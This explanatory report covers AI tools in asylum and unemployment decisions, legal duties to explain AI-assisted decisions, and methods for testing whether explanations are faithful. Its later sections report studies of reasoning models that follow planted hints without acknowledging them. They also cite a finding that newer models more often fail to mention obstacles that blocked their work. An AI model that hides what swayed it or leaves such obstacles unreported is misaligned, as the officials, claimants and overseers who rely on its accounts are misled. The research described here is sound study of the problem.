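The search tool did provide references, and caseworkers had to open the full country document before using it. Users said that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the documents accurately. These figures measure satisfaction more than accuracy, because a user who doesn't know that a relevant paragraph exists won't notice if the tool leaves it out.

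### After the pilots

The search tool went to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. In April 2026 an MP asked for the tools' error rates, and on 20 April the minister, Norris, replied with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (*Asylum*, 2026). The summary tool became operational on 27 April.

Later figures are worse. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, EIN's report on the digital rights group's investigation. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15% of the 203. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% ranges are about 17% to 28% for the first assessment and 11% to 20% for the second, both above 9%.

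The comparison is imperfect because the standard may have changed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's explanation of its marking form. A summary fails if specialists find that it does not help orient a caseworker, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. The new test is therefore probably more lenient on omissions, and the true gap could be wider than the figures show.

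Illingworth reports that 139 summaries passed the first assessment and 45 failed, but does not account for the other 19. Some of these presumably went to the second review, which included flagged summaries as well as failed ones.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticizes the department for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That figure is 203 checks divided by an estimated 70,000 cases, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The percentage hardly matters for estimating an overall error rate, since a random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. But 203 is too few to compare error rates across many nationalities or languages, or to find rare errors that could send someone back to danger.

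More seriously, checking a sample does not protect the people outside it. In the pilot, specialists removed every bad summary they found before a caseworker could read it. If the tool now produces 20,000 summaries and 15% are unfit for use, 3,000 people have a bad summary in their file, and the specialists will have found only a few dozen of those summaries. Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, but Illingworth found it had received only seven reports in four months. Even at a failure rate of 9%, this suggests caseworkers rarely notice bad summaries or rarely report them.

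Oversight of the search tool has weakened. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. In August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing had stopped, according to EIN.

Outsiders can't easily get the missing information. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by Britain's information regulator, allowed the department to withhold information about the pilots' evaluation. The borders inspectorate found last year that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied" and may examine the tools again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

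### The legal opinion and the minister's reply

In March 2026 three barristers concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools were likely to be unlawful, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion. It is not a court ruling, but asylum applicants could use its arguments to challenge decisions.

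The barristers argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or decide on the basis of a factual mistake. The department may also have a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy before using them. The barristers think fairness requires the department to tell applicants about the AI and show them the summaries.

Showing applicants the summaries would also be a good way to test their accuracy. The man in the invented example would notice at once that the summary left out his beating, whereas a caseworker would have to find it in the transcript. Applicants have an interest in the outcome, but the department could check their corrections against the interview record. At present, the department does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI.

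Before the October findings, Norris responded to a question about inaccurate summaries by saying that the tool only assists caseworkers and cannot decide a claim. Caseworkers must read all the evidence, and quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Careful reading may let them catch both inventions and omissions. However, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* points out that they do not have to verify the AI text against its source, and the requirement to read everything doesn't show how often they notice an error.

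Illingworth sees a conflict between this rule and the promised savings, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript. He thinks the tool can save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, since a reader who already knows the outline may read the same pages faster. But the pilot didn't measure whether caseworkers read faster or read less, and the minister's argument depends on which they did.

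It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group found that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures show that saving minutes on one task need not lead to faster decisions, but they don't show that AI slowed the system down, because staffing or policy changes could explain them.

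### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada's tool goes further than the Home Office's because it drafts the decision itself. When someone appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. Under the new process, a Google system reviews the hearing and documents, then proposes a ruling for the referee to approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* explains that the system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals and gives the relevant material to a language model.

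In 2025 the state described the tool as a success. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, the employment department's award entry, reports that the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency and equity. It gives no accuracy figure. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said that work that had taken a referee hours "now takes five minutes", according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. He said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took three to five to check it.

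Ten months later the tool was still not in use. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that disappointing accuracy had delayed it, and that the department expected to start using it within weeks. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and had not gathered information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

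The 2025 accounts may have described trials as if they were normal operations. Either way, an award entry that reports speed but not accuracy is poor evidence that a tool works. The speed claims have also changed. By March 2026 the department expected the AI to take five minutes and human review another 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes per ruling. That would save a lot of time on an appeal that used to take several hours, but add time to one that took ten minutes.

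No results from live use appear to have been published since then. Useful results would include how often referees changed the proposed ruling and how often a higher authority reversed the final ruling, compared with appeals decided without AI.

### What a 90% success rate proves

Nevada's contract with Google requires a 90% success rate, measured by the share of the tool's decisions that state workers judge to be correct. This standard is definite, but its value depends on how the workers judge. If they read the AI's ruling first, they may agree too readily. If they look only at who won, a ruling that reached the right result by citing the wrong law could count as a success, even though a court might overturn it.

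Since the system searches past appeals, testers have to remove each test appeal from its database, or the tool could find the old ruling and copy it. They also need new test cases after each round of repairs. Otherwise the score may rise only because the developers have fixed those particular cases.

Even a well-designed test has sampling error. Suppose state workers check 100 rulings and agree with 90. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range for the true rate:

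(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.9), *n* is the number of rulings (100) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 83% to 94%, so a tool that gets one ruling in six wrong could plausibly pass.

With 900 correct rulings out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. If the state tests only 100 rulings, about 96 must be correct for it to be confident that the true rate is above 90%. A contract should therefore specify the number of test cases and whether the 90% requirement applies to the observed rate or the bottom of the range.

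Checking for rare errors takes larger samples. If reviewers find no invented law in 100 rulings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Dividing three by the number of rulings gives this approximate upper limit, so it takes about 3,000 rulings with no invented law to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. The sample size is the number of rulings, even if each contains 40 claims, because errors in the same ruling often share a cause.

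### Letting the system decline to answer

A tool that must always produce a ruling will produce one even when a key document is missing or the law is unclear. An official can ask for a missing payslip or consult a lawyer. An AI system needs a similar option, such as returning the case with a note of what it could not establish.

Suppose a tool rules on 1,000 appeals and gets 100 wrong. If it instead declines the 200 that are hardest for it and gets 32 of the other 800 wrong, its error rate falls from 10% to 4%. Referees have to decide the 200 declined appeals without its help, but they know which ones they are. The agency should report both the share of cases the tool answers and the error rate among them, because a tool can lower its error rate by declining every difficult case.

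Leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer factual questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often they guess instead. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026), compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

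These rates are shares of the questions a model cannot answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions, one that guesses on 59% of the other 20 gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives about one. The test covers factual knowledge, so a model may behave differently when it has a case file to consult. An agency can test this by removing the decisive document from some test files and counting how often the tool reports that it cannot decide.

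A newer model may fail more often than an older one to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported this result for OpenAI's new models in two tests. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the problem, but an agency using the models in other software would have to test its own instructions.

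As a further safeguard in a benefit appeal, ordinary software can count the documents in the file, record which ones the AI system read, and block the draft if the numbers differ. If an appeal has six attachments and the system read only five, the referee should see the name of the sixth before any proposed ruling.

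## What explanation does the law require?

In most legal systems, public bodies have a *duty to give reasons*, which means they must tell people the grounds for decisions about them. This duty is much older than AI, and the letter refusing someone's benefit claim must satisfy it. The claimant has only that letter to go on, because she cannot rerun the agency's software or inspect the data used to train it.

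The duty to explain decisions developed so that people could challenge them in court, according to *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019). Someone who knows the grounds for a decision can judge whether they are worth contesting, and a court can compare them with the statute. The duty probably also improves decisions, because an official who must write down why a claim fails has to check the facts against the legal conditions first.

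The main example comes from Denmark, where municipalities compensate parents who lose earnings because they stay at home with a seriously ill child. If a municipality refuses because it doesn't consider the illness serious, its explanation has to refer to the child's illness, what counts as serious under the statute, and the difference between them. If it wrote only that the application "did not meet the criteria", the parent would not know whether to get a new medical report or give up.

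Public authorities in Denmark and Germany have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, while in France and Britain the duty comes from a patchwork of statutes and court rulings. Danish law also requires the reasons to be true, so a municipality may not give a more respectable reason in place of the real one.

The duty to give reasons is less useful against risk scores, because it applies to the decision at the end of a case. An agency often does not have to explain why it chose to investigate someone. A claimant may hand over her bank statements, receive her benefit and never learn that a model flagged her.

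### Should a machine have to explain more than an official?

Olsen and colleagues want decisions made with AI to meet the same standard of explanation as decisions made by officials. When an official refuses a claim, nobody asks for a record of her brain activity. The claimant receives a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the statute, and does not need a causal explanation of how the decision came about. Under this standard, an agency could use a model that nobody can interpret, provided that the reasons the agency gives would be good enough from a person. Olsen and colleagues favour more transparent algorithms in general, but object to making transparency a condition of using AI.

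Much of this is right. A printout of a model's 4,000 numerical weights would not help the parent decide whether to get a second medical opinion.

One proposed way to check that AI drafts meet the human standard is an "administrative Turing test", modeled on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine. An official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, picks the more convincing one, finalizes it and signs it. The agency may use AI drafts only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones.

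In a version that takes less work, the AI drafts decisions for a random share of cases, officials draft the rest, and a senior official finalizes them all. The system keeps learning from the finished decisions. The officials' drafts matter because, if doctors begin to diagnose an illness in a new way, a system that learned only from its own drafts might go on refusing the affected parents for years.

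The test mostly measures how well a draft is written, so a fluent draft with the wrong earnings limit can be more convincing than a clumsy one with the right limit. The full version also saves no drafting time, because an official still drafts every case. An agency could instead run the test on a random tenth of cases and check both drafts for accuracy.

A deeper objection is that the human standard is too lenient for a machine. Suppose a model recommends refusing the Danish parent mainly because the municipality refused most earlier applicants from her district. A language model then writes a letter explaining the refusal by the child's illness. The letter looks exactly like one from an official, but the illness had little to do with the recommendation. Officials also find respectable reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways, but a court can question an official, and one official's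 habits affect fewer cases than a model's.

Olsen and colleagues have a partial answer. If the senior official reads the medical file and concludes for herself that the illness is not serious, that is the true reason for the refusal, whatever prompted the draft. But if she signs without reading the file, the letter is untrue, and the agency can find this out only by asking what produced the recommendation, which is the causal question they wanted to avoid.

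Another objection is that a stricter standard for AI would depart from existing administrative law. It would, but legislatures can change the law, and EU law already has separate rules for automated decisions.

### The right to know the logic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The right covers at least decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

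The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good.

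A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the firm had to give CK. According to the expert, the firm had to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

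The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. They must be able to tell which of their data the system used. A formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse anyone from explaining it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one that lost her the contract.

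This is close to what Olsen and colleagues want in the form of an explanation, since neither would require the claimant to follow the mathematics. The difference is that, under the words "actually applied", reasons that would have justified the result are not enough if the system reached it in some other way.

The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that anyone who makes this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. An agency that buys a model from a vendor therefore can't refuse an explanation just because the contract has a confidentiality clause.

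The ruling is less helpful to benefit claimants in some respects. The Court reasoned that CK needed an explanation to contest the decision, and the GDPR guarantees the right to contest automated decisions based on a contract or consent. Where a statute authorizes the automation, as it usually would for benefits, that statute must provide suitable safeguards. Governments may also restrict access to information by law, for example to protect social security from fraud, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

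Enforcement is also slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna. Someone who has lost her rent money cannot wait that long to find out whether the explanation she was given was true.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one rule on explanation for the agency and another for the person affected. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits.

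Article 13 covers the information that developers must give the agency. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear, complete and correct instructions, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 13*. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A caseworker who knows that the system often misreads handwritten payslips can check those herself. Without this information, an agency may be unable to explain an output even if it wants to.

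Article 86 entitles the person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the software did not decide alone, so it also covers an official's refusal of a claim on the basis of an AI recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

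The timetable for these rules changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15: the logic of an automated decision | Yes, since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
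| AI Act Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | Unclear |
| AI Act Article 13: information for the agency | No, starts on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26: telling people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them | No, starts on 2 December 2027 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is of little use to a claimant who has been refused a benefit. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the article covers chatbots, deepfakes and some published texts. The claimant would learn that she had been chatting with a machine, but not why she was refused.

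It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. Before the change, Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The new law kept that general date and did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A government could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

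Agencies can also argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to systems they already use. The Act will apply to high-risk systems in service before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exception refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed parts, so it may also delay Article 86. It extends to new copies of an old product too. If a developer sold a benefit-scoring system to one city in 2026, another city could apparently buy the same unchanged system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises clients to build the longer deadline into procurement and contracts. This is sensible for the clients, but claimants may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation.

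Even if Article 86 applies now, people may not know that they can use it. Article 26 requires agencies to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in the decision, but this duty, which Taylor Wessing lists among an agency's obligations, starts only in December 2027. For now, a claimant should ask whether the agency used AI, and cite Article 86 together with the duty to give reasons and the GDPR.

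### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain's data protection regulator divides explanations by subject. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types, which a benefit office could apply like this:

| Type | What a refused claimant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why her claim failed |
| Responsibility | Who manages the system and who can review the decision |
| Data | Which facts about her the system used, and their sources |
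| Fairness | How the agency guards against bias, and whether it treated her like others |
| Safety and performance | How the agency made the system accurate and reliable |
| Impact | How the agency considered the system's effects on people |

The guidance does not require all six kinds of explanation every time. It separates explanations of process, which show that the agency built and ran the system responsibly, from explanations of outcome, which concern one person's result. An agency can write pages about its process without telling a claimant anything about her own case. The guidance predates Britain's 2025 reform of the law on automated decisions, but the list is still useful for spotting what a letter lacks.

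Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy that binds most federal departments, requires a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by keeping an official involved. The requirements become stricter as the likely impact of the decision rises.

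South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, entitles affected people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, but only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The Court of Justice allowed no such exception for complexity. Under the Korean wording, an agency might owe people less of an explanation if it chooses a model that is harder to interpret, which gives agencies a poor incentive.

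### Two letters about one refusal

Suppose Ines, an invented claimant in an EU country, applies for housing support for March. The law in this example sets an income limit of €1,400 a month. An AI system reads her payslip, and the agency refuses her claim. It could send her this letter:

> We have refused your application for housing support. We assessed it with an advanced AI system that considers more than 40 factors and that independent experts have tested for fairness. Your application did not reach the required score. A member of staff has reviewed this result.

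The letter doesn't meet the legal requirements, even if every sentence in it is true. It gives no legal rule and no fact about Ines, so it doesn't meet the duty to give reasons. It doesn't tell her which of her data the system used, although the Court of Justice requires this. It mentions AI without explaining what the AI did, which would not satisfy Article 86 either. Attaching the scoring formula would not fix these problems. The sentence about independent experts describes the agency's process and gives Ines nothing she could use.

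The agency could instead send this one:

> We have refused your application for housing support for March because your income was over the limit. Section 12 of the Housing Support Act sets a limit of €1,400 a month for a single person. We counted €1,520, made up of your wages of €1,260 and €260 that your March payslip lists as "adjustment". An AI system read the payslip and classified the €260 as pay for work in March. It used no other information about you. A caseworker checked the payslip, agreed with the classification and made the decision. If the €260 was for work in another month, we would count only €1,260, and you would meet the income condition. If you think we have made a mistake, you can send evidence to the address below, and a different caseworker will look at your claim. You can also appeal to the Social Tribunal within 30 days.

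Ines sees the problem immediately. The €260 was overtime from January, which her employer paid late. She sends her January timesheet, and the new caseworker can correct the figure in minutes. With only the first letter, she would have had to guess which of 40 factors to dispute.

The second letter connects the rule to the facts, which satisfies the duty to give reasons. It also identifies the data, describes what the system did and shows what would have changed the result. The agency might argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply because a caseworker made the decision. It doesn't need to win that argument, because the letter would meet those rules anyway.

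If a risk score had also flagged her claim for a closer check, the letter should mention this, since it would arguably be part of the AI's role. The agency could do so without publishing the threshold or anything else that would help people cheat.

All this depends on the letter being true. If the system also used Ines's postcode, or if the caseworker never opened the payslip, the same letter would break the Danish rule on truthful reasons and fall short of what the Court of Justice requires. Ines couldn't detect either problem from the letter, but a tribunal could if the agency had logged the data the system received and the documents the caseworker opened.

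## Does an explanation show that the output is right?

No, an explanation can be true even when the output is wrong. The second letter to Ines accurately described how the AI system had counted her late overtime, but the refusal was still a mistake. The letter would have harmed her if she had taken it as proof that the agency was right.

A correct output can also come with a false explanation. In the Danish example, the refusal could still be right, but the language model cited the child's illness when the recommendation rested mainly on the family's district. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation states what produced the output. An agency has to test it separately from whether the output is correct.

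### Four kinds of explanation

If a model is small enough to read, it can serve as its own explanation. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) describes a decision tree from Denmark's public employment service that uses only five variables. If a jobseeker is not confident of finding work, the tree assigns her an 83% risk of future unemployment, regardless of the other variables. If she is more optimistic, it uses her age, employment record and migration status to choose among three risk levels. A caseworker can show her the whole tree and point to her path through it. But even if the 83% is well calibrated, a prediction of unemployment will be wrong for about 17 of every 100 unconfident jobseekers, and the tree doesn't show which ones.

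Many models are too complex to read, so agencies use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces afterwards. A common type, *feature attribution*, estimates how much each fact in a case raised or lowered the score. LIME, a popular attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. LIME usually alters the copies at random, so a second run can rank the facts differently.

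A *counterfactual* explanation states what change would have led to a different output. For Ines, it would be "if your income had been €120 lower, your claim would have passed". Software finds these explanations by searching for small changes to the case that alter the result. There are often several, and some are useless to the person, such as being ten years older. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is right. Robodebt could have given Priya, the student in the earlier example, the true explanation that she would have had no debt if her average income had been A$200 a fortnight, even though the average was the wrong thing to measure.

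A language model can also write reasons in ordinary sentences, either for its own answer or for another model's score. Some language models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. Written explanations like these are the easiest kind to read, but the model generates them like any other text, so they may not match what determined the answer or score.

### A SHAP explanation step by step

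SHAP, another attribution method, divides a score among the facts of a case using a formula from game theory. Suppose a model gives a benefit claim a risk score of 0.50, while the average score for all claims is 0.20. SHAP might account for the difference like this:

| Fact | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | | 0.20 |
| Payroll records show more income than the claimant declared | +0.25 | 0.45 |
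| Recent change of address | +0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ten years with the same employer | −0.05 | 0.50 |

To calculate these contributions, SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. Until it adds a fact, it uses values from other claims in its place. Suppose the income difference raises the score by 0.20 if SHAP adds it before the change of address, and by 0.30 if it adds it afterwards. The average is 0.25. The change of address raises the score by 0.05 or 0.15, which averages 0.10, and the long employment always lowers it by 0.05. The contributions always add up to the difference between this claim's score and the average score. A claim with 40 facts has far too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts or estimates.

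The table fully accounts for the score, but it does not show whether the claimant did anything wrong. The +0.25 means only that the model gives higher scores to claims with this kind of income difference. If the payroll record belonged to someone else, as in Maria's case, every number in the table would be the same. The table would also look the same if the model had learned to give higher scores to people who move house only because investigators used to check them more often.

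The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the agency compared this claim only with those of other self-employed people, whose average score might be 0.40, the contributions would add up to 0.10 instead of 0.30. Both versions would be correct, but they would give the claimant different impressions of how unusual her case was.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the fact it cites and see whether the output changes. In the SHAP example, replacing the income difference with values from other claims would lower the score from 0.50 to 0.20. The drop is 0.30 rather than 0.25 because the change of address matters less without the income difference. If the score had barely changed, the explanation would be wrong. The altered case has to be realistic, because a model's score for an unrealistic one, such as a 19-year-old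 with 30 years of work history, means very little.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test for language models. In one example, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating AI tested whether the names "max" and "min" had caused the error by changing them to "a" and "b". Gemma then made the error in only one of 30 attempts. Each investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, so agencies could afford to do the same with disputed outputs. For example, if a draft ruling gives a missing payslip as its reason, staff could add a payslip to a copy of the file and run each version 30 times.

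Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects rather than the investigator's written conclusions, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which changes would affect the output.

Another test is to apply two explanation methods to the same case. If SHAP ranks the income difference first and LIME ranks the change of address first, an official should not give either as the main reason without further testing. Agreement between them is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct, because both methods feed altered cases to the model and can be misled in the same way.

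Testers can also plant an influence themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. This test is useful because they know at least part of the right answer in advance.

### Do reasoning models mention what swayed them?

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 reasoning models. Each model first answered the question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another AI judged whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Among 10,276 influenced answers, the reasoning did so 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

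| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

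The two hints with the lowest rates most resemble the contents of a case file, which may well include an earlier decision and an expert's opinion. A model drafting an appeal ruling could follow the original refusal without disclosing this.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Young later found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints in Young's study were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. When Young assessed the same answers with a different procedure, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. None of the models is newer than early 2026. An agency should therefore test the model it uses, with hints that resemble its own files.

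The final answer reveals much less than the reasoning text. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model, and found that 55.4% mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, while 11.8% mentioned it in neither. An official who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences, so the agency should keep the reasoning text if the vendor provides it.

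Tests with planted hints may understate how faithful explanations are on some tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, but it may need written steps to add up 12 months of income. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Better results on planted hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues point to a method of improving explanations that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on a more general test.

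Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not show that an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of unfaithfulness with whether answers were correct and found no consistently clear link across models and datasets. Model uncertainty tended to be higher for less faithful answers. That could help an agency choose which outputs to check, but the agency would still have to check whether they are right.

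### What explanations do to people's decisions

Explanations could still improve people's decisions by helping them notice when the AI is wrong, but the average benefit is very small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw AI advice with explanations did better than people who saw the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations. A typical person with explanations would therefore outperform about 54% of those without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The gain was 0.05 in the most reliable studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in the least reliable. Feature attribution had a small positive effect and counterfactuals had none, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

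The small average effect can combine larger effects in opposite directions. Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students AI advice on 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, because they made all the advice more persuasive. If the AI is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy overall by about 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). But at the benefit office described earlier, only a quarter of the flags were right. If the same effects applied there, explaining the flags would lower the accuracy of staff's decisions about them by about 2.4 points.

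Explanations written by a language model had a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with 320 people (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). They did not significantly change accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

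Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI answers. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation. Doctors were much harder to mislead, and explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Caseworkers who know the benefit rules well may likewise be harder to mislead than new ones.

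Incentives also affect how people use explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice when engaging with the explanation takes less effort or benefits them more. In a lending experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. Agency staff who are rewarded only for the number of cases they close could also avoid explanations.

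### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that showed how biased an AI system was. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to make parole decisions about profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice and some with both the advice and the chart. The advice was equally favourable to each race and sex, and was right exactly half the time. The researchers generated the charts randomly.

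On most measures, participants' decisions were significantly less biased with the chart than when they decided alone. Compared with balanced advice alone, the chart improved fairness only "marginally" according to the abstract, but significantly according to the conclusion. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants followed the AI's advice slightly less often with the chart, but the difference was not significant. They also found the system harder to use with the chart.

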